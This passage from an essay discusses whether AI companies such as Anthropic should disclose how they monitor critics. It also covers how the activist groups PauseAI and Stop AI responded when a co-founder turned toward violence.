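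Publishing counts would be the cheapest of these measures, and AI companies already publish similar figures. Anthropic banned 1.45 million accounts between July and December 2025, or about 7,900 a day, according to its *System Trust and Reporting* (2026). The company could also report how many people it has open files on, how many files it closed, how many people it reported to the police, and how many files began with a protest. If no files began with a protest, that would answer much of Boguslaw's charge. Someone might be able to infer from a very small number that the company had noticed him, so it could publish ranges such as "fewer than ten". The figures would not show whether one file covered a whole group, which is a reason to combine them with an audit.

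### Trust, and how activists respond to violence

Dario Amodei has blamed the public's dislike of AI on "a crisis of trust". In a post that Boguslaw quotes, he wrote that ordinary people always suspect companies, governments and the technology industry of finding new ways to cheat them. Secretly monitoring critics would give people another reason for that suspicion.

Something similar has happened with Flock's licence-plate cameras. The company has more than 120,000 across the United States, according to Axios' *Behind the massive blowback against Flock cameras* (2026), and people across the political spectrum object to them over privacy and suspected police misuse. Opponents planned a week of action, which 404 Media describes as essentially public meetings and protests, and police briefings then warned officers about it. The police had reason to be concerned because some people had vandalised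 cameras, but anyone who joined the campaign out of dislike for surveillance now has evidence that the police are watching it.

Secrecy probably explains only a little of the hostility to AI companies. Opponents of data centers mostly complain about electricity and water, and would still do so if Anthropic published every rule its security team follows. Disclosing a company's monitoring might also frighten people who hadn't known about it and discourage some of them from speaking, at least until they believed the company's limits on it.

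The Pentagon excluded Anthropic from contracts after the company refused to let the military use its models for domestic surveillance or autonomous weapons. Clubic reports that a judge in California overturned the exclusion in late August 2026 and said that the government could not use national security to retaliate against a company for criticising it. The legal rule doesn't govern how Anthropic treats its own critics, but the company would find it awkward to defend giving them less protection.

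The main activist groups reject violence but differ on which other tactics they accept. PauseAI counts property damage as violence and forbids its volunteers to break the law or obstruct anyone. Its chief executive, Maxime Fournes, told The Atlantic that its members stand in one place and perhaps speak a message. Stop AI's founders found this too timid and chose sit-ins and blockades. According to Techdirt, both groups have said they forbid even jokes about violence, though the organiser's remark about bullets shows that Stop AI did not always follow this rule.

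Stop AI expelled its co-founder in November 2025 and reported him to the police. This was a severe test for a group with four full-time members and about 15 part-time volunteers, by one count that Techdirt cites. Members told The Atlantic that nothing came of their first call to the police. PauseAI also disavowed the co-founder.

Nirit Weiss-Blatt, who blames talk of extinction for radicalising people like the co-founder, wants stronger condemnation of violence. Both the co-founder and the man accused of attacking Altman's home had spent time on the chat servers of groups that reject violence, which gives her argument some support. But people who already feared AI were likely to join such groups, so the two men's time there doesn't show that the groups made them dangerous. Stop AI's new leader had objected to the co-founder's gloomier messages before the assault, and has since promised to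 give people more hope.

The members who reported the co-founder had to warn the companies they opposed that a friend might be dangerous. An AI company could make this easier by giving protest groups a named contact on its security team and promising not to open files on the people who call. It would then be more likely to hear about a case like his on the day of the assault, which was several days before he disappeared.
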